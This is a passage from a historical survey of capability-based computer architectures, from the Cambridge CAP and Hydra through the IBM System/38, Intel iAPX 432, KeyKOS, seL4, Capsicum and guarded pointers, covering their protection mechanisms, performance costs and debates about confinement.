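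Levy reports that the designers came to feel they had much overemphasised the tree. They could stop using its lower levels but could not easily remove its effect on addressing. Every capability still referred to a table belonging to one process, so it meant nothing in another, and programs could not simply pass capabilities between processes. The four extra references came largely from an arrangement that hardly anyone used. The central tables of CAL-TSS and the System 250 show that this is a fault in one design and not in capabilities generally. A. J. Herbert, also at Cambridge, later designed a replacement with a central capability list. It ran on the same hardware with a new microprogram, and Levy credits it with correcting some of the CAP's problems.

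The group also checked its own operating system against the principle of least privilege. D. J. Cook audited the system's protection structure in 1978 and found many procedures with more access than they needed. Wilkes and Needham describe one that managed the names of permanent objects. It had started out simple, and programmers added functions to it without separating the privileges that each required. By the time anyone noticed, all the programs that used it were working, and the team had little incentive to take them apart again.

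The G segment was another source of excess privilege. It gave every procedure a capability to find out the current user's name, so a dishonest system programmer could have written a program that treated one user worse than others. Wilkes and Needham said they would use the segment less in a new version. Their account deserves some weight because they were reporting flaws in their own work. The hardware made it possible to divide privileges finely, but people still had to decide where to make the divisions and keep them up to date.

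The evidence for greater reliability is thinner. Wilkes and Needham report that the filing system very rarely needed an expert to repair it, and that when it did, the cause was usually a fault in the disc hardware. They credit the capability hardware with preventing errors elsewhere from damaging the filing system's records. But they give no count of failures and no comparison with a similar system on an ordinary computer.

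Experience also confirmed part of Fabry's case against keeping capabilities and data in separate segments. The CAP moved whole segments between disc and a main memory of 192K words, and having many small segments made that memory hard to manage. The designers sometimes combined data they would have preferred to keep apart. Wilkes and Needham still did not want tags, because of two drawbacks that Fabry had noted. The system might have to search all of memory for capabilities before removing a segment, and tags needed extra memory, which Wilkes and Needham expected to become the dominant cost of a computer. They allowed that new ideas might solve the search problem, and that having fewer small segments might save enough memory to make up for the tags.

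A user who had passed on a capability could not take it back. Wilkes and Needham regarded a capability as a ticket that stayed valid, and doubted whether revocation was necessary.

### Hydra's objects and types

Hydra's designers could not change the processor, but they could choose what a capability referred to. *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) describes a system in which everything is an object, including files, procedures, running processes and pages of memory. Each object has a type, a name that no other object ever shares, and contents divided into ordinary data and a capability list.

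On the CAP, ordinary programs could not store capabilities among their data. A Hydra programmer could build any structure out of objects that held capabilities for one another. A directory, for example, might keep file names in its data part and capabilities for the files in its capability list. A program with a capability for the directory could follow these capabilities to a file if the rights at each step allowed it.

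Programs read and changed objects by calling the kernel. "Getdata" copied information out of an object's data part, and "Load" copied a capability out of its list. "Store" put a capability into an object's list and could remove some of the capability's rights when doing so. Two users with access to the same object could therefore share a file through it, with one storing a read-only capability for the file and the other loading it.

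Each capability had 24 bits for rights. Sixteen were for rights that meant the same for every object, such as permission to load capabilities from its list. The programmers of each object type defined the other eight. In one of Cohen and Jefferson's examples, the fifth of these eight bits allows the holder to read a file and the second allows writing. The kernel did not need to interpret these bits, because it only checked that the required ones were present, which took a single comparison.

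Users could define new types. A type was itself an object, and its capability list held capabilities for the procedures that worked on objects of that type. For example, anyone with a capability for a file could use the TCALL operation to call its type's procedures through the file, without needing a capability for the type.

This left a difficulty. People who use a file should not be able to tamper with the way the file system stores it, so their capabilities must not include rights to the object's contents. But the file system's procedures need those rights, and the user is the one who hands them the file. Hydra solved this by amplification, which gives a procedure more rights to an object than its caller had. Cohen and Jefferson illustrate it with a procedure that adds data to the end of a file:

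1. The user calls the procedure, passing a capability for the new data and one for the file. The capability for the file includes the right to append but not the right to change the object's contents directly.
2. The kernel creates a new protection domain and copies the procedure's own capabilities into it.
3. The kernel compares the file capability with a template stored in the procedure, which specifies a type and the rights the caller must have. If they match, the kernel places in the new domain a capability for the same file, with the greater rights that the template lists.
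4. The procedure uses these rights to change the file. When it returns, the kernel destroys the domain and the amplified capability with it.

Only someone with a suitable capability for the file type could make such a template, and Cohen and Jefferson expected a type's programmers to keep these templates to themselves.

Capability systems normally follow a rule called monotonicity, under which a capability derived from another can never carry more rights or wider bounds than the original. Amplification was a deliberate exception. The CAP could protect an object's contents without amplification by creating a new copy of the managing procedure for each object and putting the capability for the contents in that copy's R segment. Hydra needed only one set of procedures for all the objects of a type. Making a copy for every new object took time and storage, and Levy writes that the CAP's operating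 system rarely did this for that reason. It generally used a software capability instead, which was a pattern of bits interpreted by a procedure rather than by the hardware. The pattern was kept in a capability segment, where users could not forge it.

### Mutual suspicion and confinement

Hydra's procedure call handled mutual suspicion much as ENTER did. The called procedure received only its own capabilities and those its caller passed, and the caller received only what the procedure returned. Hydra also let callers remove rights from each argument as they passed it. Amplification could restore some of those rights, but only for objects the caller had passed, and only in procedures belonging to the object's type.

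Sometimes a caller does not fully trust those procedures either. Cohen and Jefferson imagine a user who urgently needs a printed listing of a file just after learning that a bug in the listing procedure might erase it. She cannot make a copy first, because the copying procedure may have the same bug. Hydra therefore had a separate "modify" right. Every operation that changed an object required this right, and amplification could not restore it. If she removed it from the capability she passed, the procedure could not use that capability to damage the file or any object within it. This also prevented the procedure from reorganising the file before listing it, which it might have good reason to do.

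Two rights, used in two places, solved several problems of this kind. One was the "environment" right, without which a program could not store a capability in any other object. Amplification could not restore either right.

| The caller wants the procedure not to | Right to remove | From the capability for |
|---|---|---|
| change an object it receives | modify | the object |
| keep access to the object after it returns | environment | the object |
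| pass information to anyone else | modify | the procedure |
| put an object it already shares with others into a new file | environment | the procedure |

The third row is the confinement problem. Cohen and Jefferson's example is a user who gives a tax program an object containing details of his income. He expects the program to leave a completed tax form in the same object, but the programmer may have written it to send the details to a spy. Letting the program read only some of the details would not help, because it needs all of them to work out the tax.

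The user removes the modify right from his capability for the program before calling it. The kernel then removes the modify right from every capability that the new domain inherits from the program, including the capability for any object the program shares with the spy, so the program can no longer write to that object. It can still write to the user's object, because the kernel leaves the arguments unchanged. It can also create new objects and write to them, but it cannot put capabilities for them anywhere the spy can look. If it calls another of its own procedures to send the information, the kernel confines that procedure too, because the capability for it has also lost the modify right.

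This does not close every channel. The program could vary its use of memory in a pattern that slows other programs, and the spy could measure the delays. Cohen and Jefferson acknowledge such covert channels but expect them to carry information only slowly. They also leave unsolved the case of a confined program that must produce a bill. The amount charged could encode something about the user's income, so he must either pay a fixed price or accept the risk. Hydra did not attempt a solution, which would have to let the bill depend on some of the information he supplied but not the rest.

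Cohen and Jefferson support these solutions by reasoning about what each rule permits rather than by reporting failed attacks. The reasoning is easy to check, but it assumes that the kernel has no errors. In 1975 the team had also not finished its mechanism for revocation, or the one meant to guarantee users that nobody could change or withdraw an object they relied on.

### The price of changing domains

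Cohen and Jefferson thought that every procedure should ideally run in its own protection domain, even one that only calculates a square root. In Hydra, however, changing domains added "considerable" overhead, which they do not quantify but attribute to the PDP-11 and to "certain design flaws" in Hydra itself. Users therefore created a Hydra procedure only when the caller or the supplier needed protection, or when the procedure was so large that the extra time did not matter. A compiler was a typical example.

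The PDP-11 also could not make an object's data part directly available to a program, so the program had to call the kernel to copy data in or out. It divided memory into pages of 4,096 words, whereas the CAP could protect a segment of any length, down to a single word.

In a paper that Wilkes and Needham reprint in their book, Herbert discussed Hydra and CAL-TSS and estimated that changing domain in software was perhaps 1,000 times slower than a simple procedure call in hardware. He was making a case for hardware support. His comparison was with a simple call, not with ENTER on the CAP, so the figure does not show how much time the Cambridge hardware saved.

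His other argument, which does not depend on the figure, is that slow kernel calls give designers a reason to combine several operations into one, so that programs make fewer calls. The kernel then becomes larger and more complicated, and probably contains more errors, although all the protection depends on it. Herbert proposed moving the kernel's basic functions into the microprogram, but warned that this would save little time if each function still took many steps.

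The CAP's designers had hardware support from the start but still used protection domains sparingly. Wilkes and Needham write that changing domains will always involve some overhead, which limits how finely a practical designer will divide a system. They had found it inconvenient and inefficient to set up a separate protected procedure for every action they wanted to protect, which was another reason for using software capabilities. They still built an entire operating system out of protected procedures and considered these procedures the project's most important lesson. They advised designers of future computers to think carefully about how hardware should support them.

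## IBM System/38 and Intel iAPX 432

IBM and Intel soon tried to sell computers built on the same ideas as the Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon research machines. IBM announced the System/38, a business computer, in 1978 and delivered it in 1980, and its descendants are still on sale. Intel launched the iAPX 432, a set of microprocessor chips, in 1981 and officially cancelled it in 1986, according to The Chip Letter's *iAPX432*.

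Levy's *The IBM System/38* traces the machine to IBM's Future System project of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Designers in Rochester, Minnesota, used ideas from the project in a computer for transactions and databases. At first, customers could program it only in the business languages COBOL and RPG III. Intel's designers began with a more radical plan in 1975. Levy's *The Intel iAPX 432* describes it as an attempt to build a system much like Hydra in silicon. Intel's commercial aim, according to its *iAPX 432 Object Primer* (1981), was to reduce the cost of software, which had become much of a system's cost as hardware got cheaper.

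### Tagged pointers on the System/38

IBM called the System/38's capabilities "pointers". Each was 16 bytes long and referred either to a whole object, such as a program or a message queue, or to a particular place inside a segment or program. Because the System/38 had tagged memory, programs could store pointers among ordinary data, which the CAP and the System 250 did not allow. Each word occupied 40 bits of physical memory, with 32 for data, seven for error correction and one for a tag that programs could not see.

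When a program stored a pointer with an instruction designed for storing pointers, the hardware set the tags on all four words the pointer occupied. The program could later read those words as data. If it changed any of them with an ordinary instruction, the microcode cleared that word's tag, and the program could no longer use the pointer.

The System/38 required every pointer to start at an address that was a multiple of 16, because four set tags alone did not prove that a pointer was genuine. Without this rule, if one pointer occupied bytes 0 to 15 and another occupied bytes 16 to 31, a program could present bytes 8 to 23 as a pointer. All four words would have their tags set, even though they combined half of each pointer. Levy notes in *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* that a second tag bit on each word, marking the start of a pointer, would have made the rule unnecessary.

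The tags added about 3% to the memory needed for data. The system also had to preserve them on disk. A page held 512 bytes and therefore at most 32 pointers, so 32 bits were enough to record which positions contained one. The hardware put these bits in unused space inside the first pointer on the page and stored that pointer's position in an eight-byte header. It reconstructed the tags when it read the page back into memory.

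### One address space and two kinds of pointer

Every object on the System/38, whether in main memory or on disk, had an address in a single 64-bit address space. The microcode moved data between memory and disk, so programs did not need a traditional file system. Part of each address was a 40-bit number that identified a group of segments, which allowed more than a trillion groups. The system never reused a number, so a pointer to a deleted object caused an error instead of reaching a newer object. CAL-TSS had achieved the same protection with its unique identifiers.

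The single address space created a problem for database programmers. They sometimes need to be certain that a change has reached the disk, but a program that cannot distinguish disk from memory has no way to ensure this. IBM's operating system let them specify how often it backed up a particular object.

IBM also wanted owners to be able to withdraw access. Each user had a profile, which listed the objects the user owned and any others that the user could access, with the permitted operations. An owner could add an object to someone else's profile and remove it later. This was an access-control list in all but layout, and IBM combined it with capabilities by providing two kinds of pointer:

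| | Authorised pointer | Unauthorised pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | object's identifier and access rights | object's identifier only |
| What the system checks | rights in the pointer | profile of the process using it |
| Effect of passing it to another user | passes on the access too | gives no access unless that user already has it |
| Can the owner withdraw access? | no | yes |

Only a user with authority to manage an object could make an authorised pointer to it, and the pointer could not carry rights that the user lacked. Unauthorised pointers were slower because of the additional check. They also made it harder to share a tree of linked segments, because the owner had to grant each recipient access to every segment separately. Levy does not regard unauthorised pointers as capabilities in the traditional sense, since the same pointer can permit different operations for different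 users. IBM had gone back to access lists wherever an owner needed to revoke access.

Protected procedures also worked through profiles. A program's owner could let it use the owner's profile as well as its caller's. In the example of the audited records, user A's program could then read A's records while working for user B. But the program would hold authority from both users, as Tymshare's compiler had in Hardy's story, and an unauthorised pointer did not specify whose authority to use. The program could also normally use everything in its caller's profile, though IBM provided a way to restrict this. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, such a program had received only the capabilities that the caller chose to pass.

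### The hidden machine

Compilers for the System/38 translated application programs into an intermediate language that had no registers and one "add" instruction that worked on every type of number. An instruction called CREATE PROGRAM then translated this language into the processor's own instructions and stored the result in an object that nobody could examine. IBM could therefore redesign the processor, or move a function from software into microcode, without affecting customers' programs. Levy reports that IBM had already moved some functions into microcode on newer models. The system behind this interface had about 900,000 lines of operating system and related software and another 400,000 lines of microcode.

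IBM introduced the AS/400 as the System/38's successor in 1988, and the line continues today as IBM i. In 1995 IBM moved the AS/400 to PowerPC processors, which had a different instruction set. Programs that still included their intermediate form could be translated again for the new hardware, as the original designers had intended. IBM also kept the 16-byte tagged pointers and the single address space. But it withdrew authorised pointers from ordinary programs. A program's pointer to a file or a queue now identifies the object, and the user's profile determines what the program may do with it. Tagged pointers have been in commercial use since 1980, but for much of that time they have served mainly as addresses that programs cannot forge, while access lists have determined most permissions.

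### Objects in Intel's chips

Intel followed the capability model more strictly. The 432 had no privileged mode, and it represented everything as an object, including the processors. It had an instruction for amplification, the operation that let Hydra's procedures gain extra rights to objects of their own type. The main processor occupied two chips with more than 160,000 components, and a third chip handled communication with other devices. Designing and laying out the three chips took more than 100 person-years.

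Intel's name for a capability was an access descriptor. It was 32 bits long and contained access rights and two 12-bit numbers. To read a byte through one, the processor took these steps:

1. It fetched the access descriptor from memory.
2. It used one of the numbers to find an entry in the Object Table Directory, which gave the location of an object table.
3. It used the other number to find an entry in that table, which gave the object's address, length and type.
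4. It checked the access against the rights and the length, then fetched the byte.

A 12-bit number has 4,096 possible values, so the 432 could have 4,096 tables of 4,096 objects each, or about 16 million objects. Dividing the tables into two levels saved main memory. The System 250's single table could grow to 589K bytes and had to stay in memory. The 432 had to keep only its directory of at most 64K bytes in memory and could move the object tables to disk.

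Each access could require four memory references: one to fetch the access descriptor, two for table lookups, and one to the byte itself. Levy considered the table lookups comparable to the work of any conventional virtual memory system. Fetching the access descriptor was the extra work specific to capabilities. The processor had small caches that stored recent translations.

Unlike the System/38, the 432 reused table entries, so an old access descriptor might refer to a new object. Intel prevented this for short-lived objects by numbering procedure calls by depth. Suppose a procedure at level 5 creates a temporary object. It may pass an access descriptor for the object to a procedure it calls at level 6, but the hardware will not let any program store that descriptor in a segment created at level 4 or below, because the segment would outlast the object. When the level 5 procedure returns,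 every place that could hold the descriptor disappears along with the object. Longer-lived objects came from a separate pool of memory, and a garbage collector reclaimed their space once no program could reach them.

### Tags or capability lists

The System/38 used tags to distinguish capabilities from data, while the iAPX 432 stored the two separately. Fabry had predicted in 1974 that tags would replace separate storage. Levy quoted the prediction in 1984 and wrote that it "may be too soon to tell", but that separate storage had dominated so far. He thought high-level languages were probably the reason. A compiler can split a customer record into one part for data and another for capabilities, or store a capability's position in a list in place of the capability itself, without the programmer having to notice. Capability lists also made instructions shorter, because a position in a short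 list takes fewer bits than a full memory address.

Levy defended lists on some points, but he wrote that the cost of the extra memory for tags should no longer matter. The 432 itself had moved partway towards mixed storage. Its first version kept data and access descriptors in separate segments, but a later one divided each segment into two parts, one for data and one for access descriptors. This arrangement, which StarOS had also used, halved the number of segments that most objects needed, but programmers still could not place a capability next to the data it belonged with.

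Levy was right about the number of designs, since the System/38 was the only recent capability machine in his survey with tags. But he also expected the System/38 to become the most widespread object-based computer, at least in the immediate future. Experience with the CAP had confirmed Fabry's objection to lists, even though most designers still used them. CHERI later returned to 16-byte tagged pointers.

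### The cost of a procedure call

The builders of the CAP and Hydra used protected procedures sparingly because changing protection domains took time. Programmers on Intel's iAPX 432 could not avoid the change, because every CALL instruction set up a new "context object" that defined everything the called procedure could reach. This was true even when the caller was in the same module and needed much the same objects.

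On early iAPX 432 prototypes, a procedure call took 300 microseconds, largely because the processor had to allocate memory for the context each time. Intel then changed the design so that the operating system prepared a chain of contexts in advance and the processor took the next one. This change and a faster way to allocate short-lived objects reduced the time to under 100 microseconds.

### Why the 432 was slow

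By 1983, universities and customers had just over 100 systems using the 432, which Levy calls a small number for a microprocessor. He attributes this partly to Intel marketing the 432 before its hardware and software were ready. *the complex history of intel i960 risc* (2023) adds that the 432 arrived years late and performed worse than Intel's 8086, a simpler chip that the company had regarded as a stopgap.

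The best-known early measurements of the 432 come from a 1982 evaluation by P. M. Hansen and colleagues. *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) cites it among the published tests in which the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long to run small programs as a VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer without capability hardware. Such comparisons show how slow the whole system was, but they cannot separate the effect of capabilities from the effects of the compiler, the memory or the circuits.

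Colwell's group at Carnegie Mellon tried to separate them. The researchers ran small benchmark programs on Intel's own simulator of the 432, which recorded what the processor did in every clock cycle. Colwell, Edward Gehringer and Douglas Jensen published a fuller analysis in 1988, whose estimates appear in a summary by Smotherman, in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*. The main figures from the two papers are:

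| Cause | Estimated effect | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| poor code from the compiler | 25–35% of throughput lost | 1988 |
| weaknesses in the instruction set | another 5–10% lost | 1988 |
| waiting for memory | 25–40% of the processor's time | 1985 |
| waiting for instructions to be decoded | 3% of the processor's time | 1985 |
| a protected context for every call | one benchmark, Dhrystone, would run 20% faster with unprotected calls where appropriate | 1985 |
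| the 432's style of object support | two to three times slower, even with the other faults corrected | 1988 |

The effects overlap, so the percentages cannot be added. For example, a program that makes needless memory references also spends more time waiting for memory.

The compiler for Ada, the language Intel had chosen for the machine, did almost no optimisation. Its code repeated calculations whose results it already had and made unnecessary changes to the set of objects a procedure could address. According to *Revisiting the Intel 432* (2008), an essay on the 1988 paper, the compiler put every function in its own environment, so every function call switched environments.

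Several of the hardware faults also did not follow from the use of capabilities. The 432 had no data registers and no data or instruction cache, so it accessed memory far more often than other processors. Its instructions could not contain constants other than 0 and 1, so programs had to fetch any other constant from memory. Addresses and data shared 16 pins, and Intel's standard development system used a slow memory connection designed for reliability. The 1988 paper proposed registers, a cache for access descriptors, wider data paths and a few smaller changes.

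Even after these corrections, Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen expected object support to make the 432 two to three times slower. They assigned a smaller penalty to the compiler, since recovering the 35% of throughput lost to it would make a program only about one and a half times as fast. If the 432 was 10 to 20 times slower in total, causes other than object support accounted for a factor of roughly three to ten. This estimate is rough because the total comes from a comparison with the VAX, which differed from the 432 in many other ways. It suggests that object support was a major cause of the slowness, but that the other causes combined slowed the machine by at least about as large a factor.

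Capabilities were only part of that object support. The 432 also allocated memory in hardware, checked the types of objects and built a new protection domain for every call. The CAP used capabilities without creating a new domain for every call. The factor of two to three is therefore better read as the overhead of Intel's whole scheme than as the overhead of checking a capability.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Intel had designed the 432 for large systems with many cooperating processes, but its simulator was too unwieldy for large programs, so Colwell's group tested small ones. Colwell and colleagues cite separate work showing that the 432's microcode passed messages between processes much faster than equivalent software, an advantage that small benchmarks would miss. However, the performance lost to the compiler was partly due to capabilities. The compiler changed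 environments needlessly, and each change was slow because the 432's environments were protected. A poor compiler for an ordinary processor, which had no protected environments, could not have made the same mistake.

A hobbyist's test supports blaming the compiler for the 432's poor performance, at least in arithmetic. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) reports that he wrote a program by hand to calculate 2,048 digits of pi, and that an 8086 took 2.5 times as long as the 432 to run the same algorithm. David Chisnall, commenting on spc476's forum post *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?*, objected that calculating pi is almost entirely arithmetic and involves no memory management. The test therefore leaves out most of the work Intel built the object hardware to do.

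It is harder to resolve the disagreement over why the 432 lacked registers and caches. *Revisiting the Intel 432* argues that the object hardware took up so much of the chip that Intel had to leave out ordinary features. If so, some of the losses that the 1988 paper attributed to other faults were indirect effects of the capability design. Colwell rejected a narrower version of this argument in 1995 newsgroup posts that Smotherman reproduces. A critic had claimed that Intel cut down the address cache to make it fit. Colwell replied that he had no evidence of this, and that his simulations showed the cache was large enough with only four entries. His reply does not cover the missing registers or the missing data and instruction caches. His simulations also could not show what Intel would have done with the space if it had left out the object hardware, since, as he remarked in the same posts,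 computer architects never get to build a design twice to see what difference one choice makes.

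## Capabilities outside mainstream processors, 1984–2010

### Levy's balance sheet

Levy finished his survey in 1984, two years before Intel cancelled the 432. Its closing chapter, *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, weighs six benefits of capability machines against their problems. Users can share objects easily, because a capability means the same thing in every process. One mechanism names every kind of object. Each procedure can run with only the objects it needs. The machine needs no privileged mode, so users can extend the operating system with ordinary programs. Objects can stay in long-term storage without a separate file system. Because the machine distinguishes addresses from data, software can trace which objects are still in use.

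He also listed six problems:

| Problem | Levy's explanation |
|---|---|
| storage | a System/38 capability takes 16 bytes; one on the 432 takes four, but the tables need another 16 for each object |
| abandoned objects | the system has to find and delete objects that no program can reach any longer |
| reused identifiers | before a new object can take over an old one's identifier, the system must find any leftover capabilities, which on a tagged machine could be anywhere in memory |
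| protected calls | each call sets up a new addressing environment, and the cost may push programmers towards the style the designers wanted to avoid |
| memory references | each access needs a capability and several table entries, though caches and capability registers help |
| secrecy | holders can usually pass capabilities on freely, and it is hard to find out who has access to an object |

A system can count the capabilities for each object and delete the object when the count reaches zero, but this misses some abandoned objects. If two objects hold capabilities for each other, neither count reaches zero, even when no user can reach either of them. The system therefore has to start from each user's main directory, follow every capability it finds, and delete whatever it has not reached. It has to do this while programs go on creating and copying capabilities.

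Levy blamed the slowness of many early capability machines on peculiarities of their designs or on unsuitable hardware. He thought there was probably no inherent reason a capability machine could not be as fast as a conventional one. He predicted that the future of capability machines would depend on object-based programming, in which programmers bundle data with the procedures allowed to work on it.

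Object-based programming succeeded with C++ and later Java, which became two of the most widely used languages, but their programs ran on conventional processors. Levy had noted that special languages could support objects on such machines, and thought capabilities would add run-time protection, which programmers mostly did without. Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that a C++ program can turn an integer into a pointer. Java forbids this, but its global variables let two objects affect each other even when neither holds a reference to the other.

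### Simple processors and flat memory

While Intel was moving memory allocation and message passing into hardware, other designers were removing functions from it. Their reduced instruction set computers (RISC) had a small number of simple instructions, most of which took one clock cycle, and left more complicated operations to the compiler. MIPS, Sun and Acorn produced RISC processors in the 1980s. Acorn's was the ARM, which gave its name to the company that later built Morello.

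RISC processors typically relied on pages and a privileged mode for protection, and gave each program one flat range of addresses. This suited C, whose programmers often treated pointers as integers. It also suited Unix, which was written mostly in C and which users could move to a new processor by recompiling most of it.

Intel's mainstream processors kept segments. On the 80386 a segment could be as large as 2³² bytes, but a program that used several needed awkward 48-bit pointers. Unix and Windows generally made each segment cover the whole address space and relied on page tables for protection.

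Pages also made sharing memory laborious. If ten processes share 1,000 pages, the operating system has to maintain 10,000 table entries. Unix granted access to files by user account, so every program a person ran could normally open all of that person's files. Miller and Shapiro point out that even a game of Solitaire could read the player's email and send it to someone else.

### Capability operating systems

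Some designers kept capabilities but stored them in the kernel, as Hydra's designers had done. They used ordinary processors, whose memory-management units kept programs out of the kernel's memory.

KeyKOS, the system Hardy worked on, ran on IBM mainframes. It used factories, which made new copies of programs, to address the confinement problem that Hydra's designers had illustrated with the tax program and the spy. A program's supplier gave its factory the code and the capabilities that each copy would start with. Before requesting a copy, a customer could ask whether any of those capabilities would let the copy send information out. If none did, the copy could communicate only through capabilities the customer gave it. The customer could therefore keep its data from the supplier without having to see the supplier's code.

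EROS, which Jonathan Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania described in 1999, brought the KeyKOS design to personal computers. It shows how a capability system can withdraw access, using a method that *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces to David Redell's 1974 dissertation. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a file for a while. She gives him a capability for a forwarder, a small object that passes each request on to the file, and keeps another capability that can switch the forwarder off. If Bob gives a copy of his to Ted, Ted's requests go through the same forwarder, so Alice can cut off both of them at once, even though they still hold their capabilities.

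A forwarder adds a step to every request. KeyKOS and EROS reduced the delay by storing the result of following the chain, much as the CAP's capability unit had done. The method also works only if programs use the object solely by sending it messages, because a forwarder can't relay anything else.

seL4, a small kernel developed at the Australian research centre NICTA, withdraws access by keeping records. When the computer starts, the kernel gives the first program capabilities for all the free memory. A program that wants a new thread or page table presents one of these, and the kernel builds the object in the memory it covers. The kernel also records which capabilities derive from which. When a program revokes a capability's descendants, the kernel finds and deletes them all, including copies that other programs hold, and the memory is then free for another use. This solves Levy's problem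 of leftover capabilities without a search of all memory, but programs have to manage memory that most kernels would manage for them. In 2009 the developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code met its specification, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code were correct. Protection in Hydra had rested on a similar assumption about its kernel, but nobody had proved it.

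KeyKOS, EROS and seL4 all required programmers to write software for a new system. Capsicum, which researchers at Cambridge and Google presented in 2010, added capabilities to FreeBSD, a version of Unix. It built on something Unix already had, which Miller and Shapiro illustrate with two commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

`cp` receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. For `cat`, the command interpreter opens both files and passes in two file descriptors, which are numbers that refer to entries in a table the kernel keeps for the process. Each entry both identifies an open file and allows its use, so Miller, Yee and Shapiro regard descriptors as almost the same as capabilities. `cat` needs only these two descriptors, but Unix still lets it open all the user's other files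 by name.

Capsicum lets a program give up that access. A program that decompresses a photograph might do so like this:

```c
int in  = open("photo.gz", O_RDONLY);
int out = open("photo", O_WRONLY | O_CREAT, 0600);
if (cap_enter() != 0)      // give up opening things by name
    exit(1);               // stop if that fails
decompress(in, out);
```

After `cap_enter` succeeds, the kernel stops the process from reaching files by ordinary path names or opening new network connections by address, and the process cannot undo this. If a malicious photograph exploits a bug in `decompress`, the attacker gains access to two files and the process's own memory, but not to the user's email. Capsicum also lets programmers limit a descriptor's rights. Without such limits, a program on ordinary Unix could use a descriptor opened only for reading to change the file's permissions.

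Programmers could adapt existing Unix programs to Capsicum one at a time, but it protected only whole processes. All the code in a process shared its descriptors and memory, so Capsicum could not stop the buffer overflow in `greet`.

### Guarded pointers

Protecting eight bytes at a time needed help from the processor, and a group at MIT designed a way to provide it without the lookup tables of the earlier machines. The group's M-Machine was a parallel computer whose processor chips could each hold sixteen user threads (separate sequences of instructions) and switch between them on every clock cycle. The threads might belong to different users, but there was no time to load new page tables at each switch. *Hardware Support for Fast Capability-based Addressing* (Carter, Keckler and Dally, 1994) describes the solution, the guarded pointer, which contains everything the processor needs to check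 an access:

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| tag | 1 | marks the word as a pointer |
| permissions | 4 | gives the permitted uses |
| length | 6 | gives the segment's length as a power of two |
| address | 54 | gives the byte the pointer refers to |

Only the tag lies outside the 64-bit word. The pointer needs no separate field for the segment's starting address, because every segment's length is a power of two and the segment starts at a multiple of that length.

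The array `name` in `greet` fits this rule. It is 8 bytes long, or 2³, so the length field contains 3. It starts at address 1000, which is a multiple of 8. The last three binary digits of an address therefore give a position inside the array, and the digits before them identify the array itself:

| Address | Digits that identify the segment | Last three digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1000, first byte | 1111101 | 000 |
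| 1007, last byte | 1111101 | 111 |
| 1008, past the end | 1111110 | 000 |

When the loop in `greet` tries to move the pointer from 1007 to 1008, the processor compares the identifying digits before and after. They differ, so it raises an exception before the program writes anything.

Earlier machines used tables to translate a capability into an address, and then usually had to translate that address into a physical one. Carter and colleagues blame the delay from both translations for keeping capabilities out of wide use, but they present no measurements of it. Guarded pointers removed the first translation, and the M-Machine needed the second only when the data was not already in its cache.

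Ordinary programs on the M-Machine could only narrow a pointer's bounds or reduce its permissions. If a program used a pointer in ordinary arithmetic, the result lost its tag. Unlike the CAP and the 432, the M-Machine had a privileged mode in which an instruction could turn any integer into a pointer, so all the protection depended on the code that ran in that mode.

The design also reduced the overhead of calling protected procedures by letting programs call them without the kernel. A program jumped to an "enter" pointer, which it could not modify or use to read memory. The jump converted this into a pointer that could run the procedure's code, and the procedure then loaded its private pointers from its own segment. This protected the procedure from its caller. If the caller also needed protection from the procedure, it first saved its own pointers in a separate segment and erased them from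 its registers. It then passed the procedure an enter pointer to that segment, which the procedure used to return. This gave both sides the protection that Dennis and Van Horn had wanted, but the caller had to do the extra work on each call.

Carter and colleagues estimated that the tags required about 1.5% more memory. The other fields left 54 bits of each 64-bit pointer for the address. They thought this would be ample for the immediate future, since a leading processor of the time, the DEC Alpha 21064, used only 43. Rounding lengths up to a power of two wasted addresses, but they argued that it wasted little physical memory because the system allocated that by the page. This is true of objects larger than a page, but a 9-byte object still needs a 16-byte segment. In their scheme for compiling C programs that convert between pointers and integers, an integer converted back became a pointer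 into the process's general data segment, without the original object's bounds.

Removing the tables made revocation harder. On the System 250 or the 432, the operating system could change a single table entry to affect every capability for an object. With guarded pointers, it had to either search the whole address space for copies or remove the object's page from the page table, which affected every other object on that page. A program could also place an object behind a protected procedure that checked each request, but Carter and colleagues recommended this only for objects that programs used rarely or always through such a procedure. The system still had to search for leftover pointers before it could reuse addresses, as Levy had warned of tagged machines. Carter and colleagues' paper gives no running times and bases its claim of speed on the steps the design removed.

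### Whether capabilities can keep secrets

Levy had called it an open question whether capabilities could support a secure system. W. E. Boebert argued that they could not support one that protected military secrets, in a paper presented in September 1984 at the *7th DoD/NBS Computer Security Conference* (NIST, 1984) in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Military systems give each user a clearance and each document a classification, and enforce two rules. Users may read only documents classified at or below their clearance, and may write only to documents classified at or above it. The second rule, which security researchers call the *-property, prevents users from copying a secret into a less secret document.

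Miller and colleagues set out his argument using two users and two memory segments. Alice has a low clearance and Bob a high one. The segments are called Low and High after their classifications. A trusted part of the system hands out capabilities according to the rules, so Alice can read and write Low and can write to High. Bob can read and write High and can read Low. The attack takes three steps:

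1. Alice writes her capability for writing to Low into the Low segment itself.
2. Bob reads Low, as the rules allow, and obtains that capability.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses Alice's capability to write it into Low, where she can read it.

Each step uses only capabilities that the user legitimately holds, but the steps together break the rule on writing. Boebert concluded that an "unmodified" capability machine, in which capabilities alone control programs' access to stored objects, could not enforce that rule.

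Paul Karger and A. J. Herbert, who had redesigned the CAP's protection system, had proposed an "augmented" capability architecture for such rules a few months earlier (dblp, *5th S&P 1984*, 1984). In *Improving security and performance for capability systems* (1988), Karger wrote that capability systems had a "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", although he acknowledged that KeyKOS had solved it with factories.

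Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. In most capability systems, reading a capability and reading data are separate operations, so the system can allow one and forbid the other. The trusted part of the system would then hand out these permissions:

| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | read and write data and capabilities | write data |
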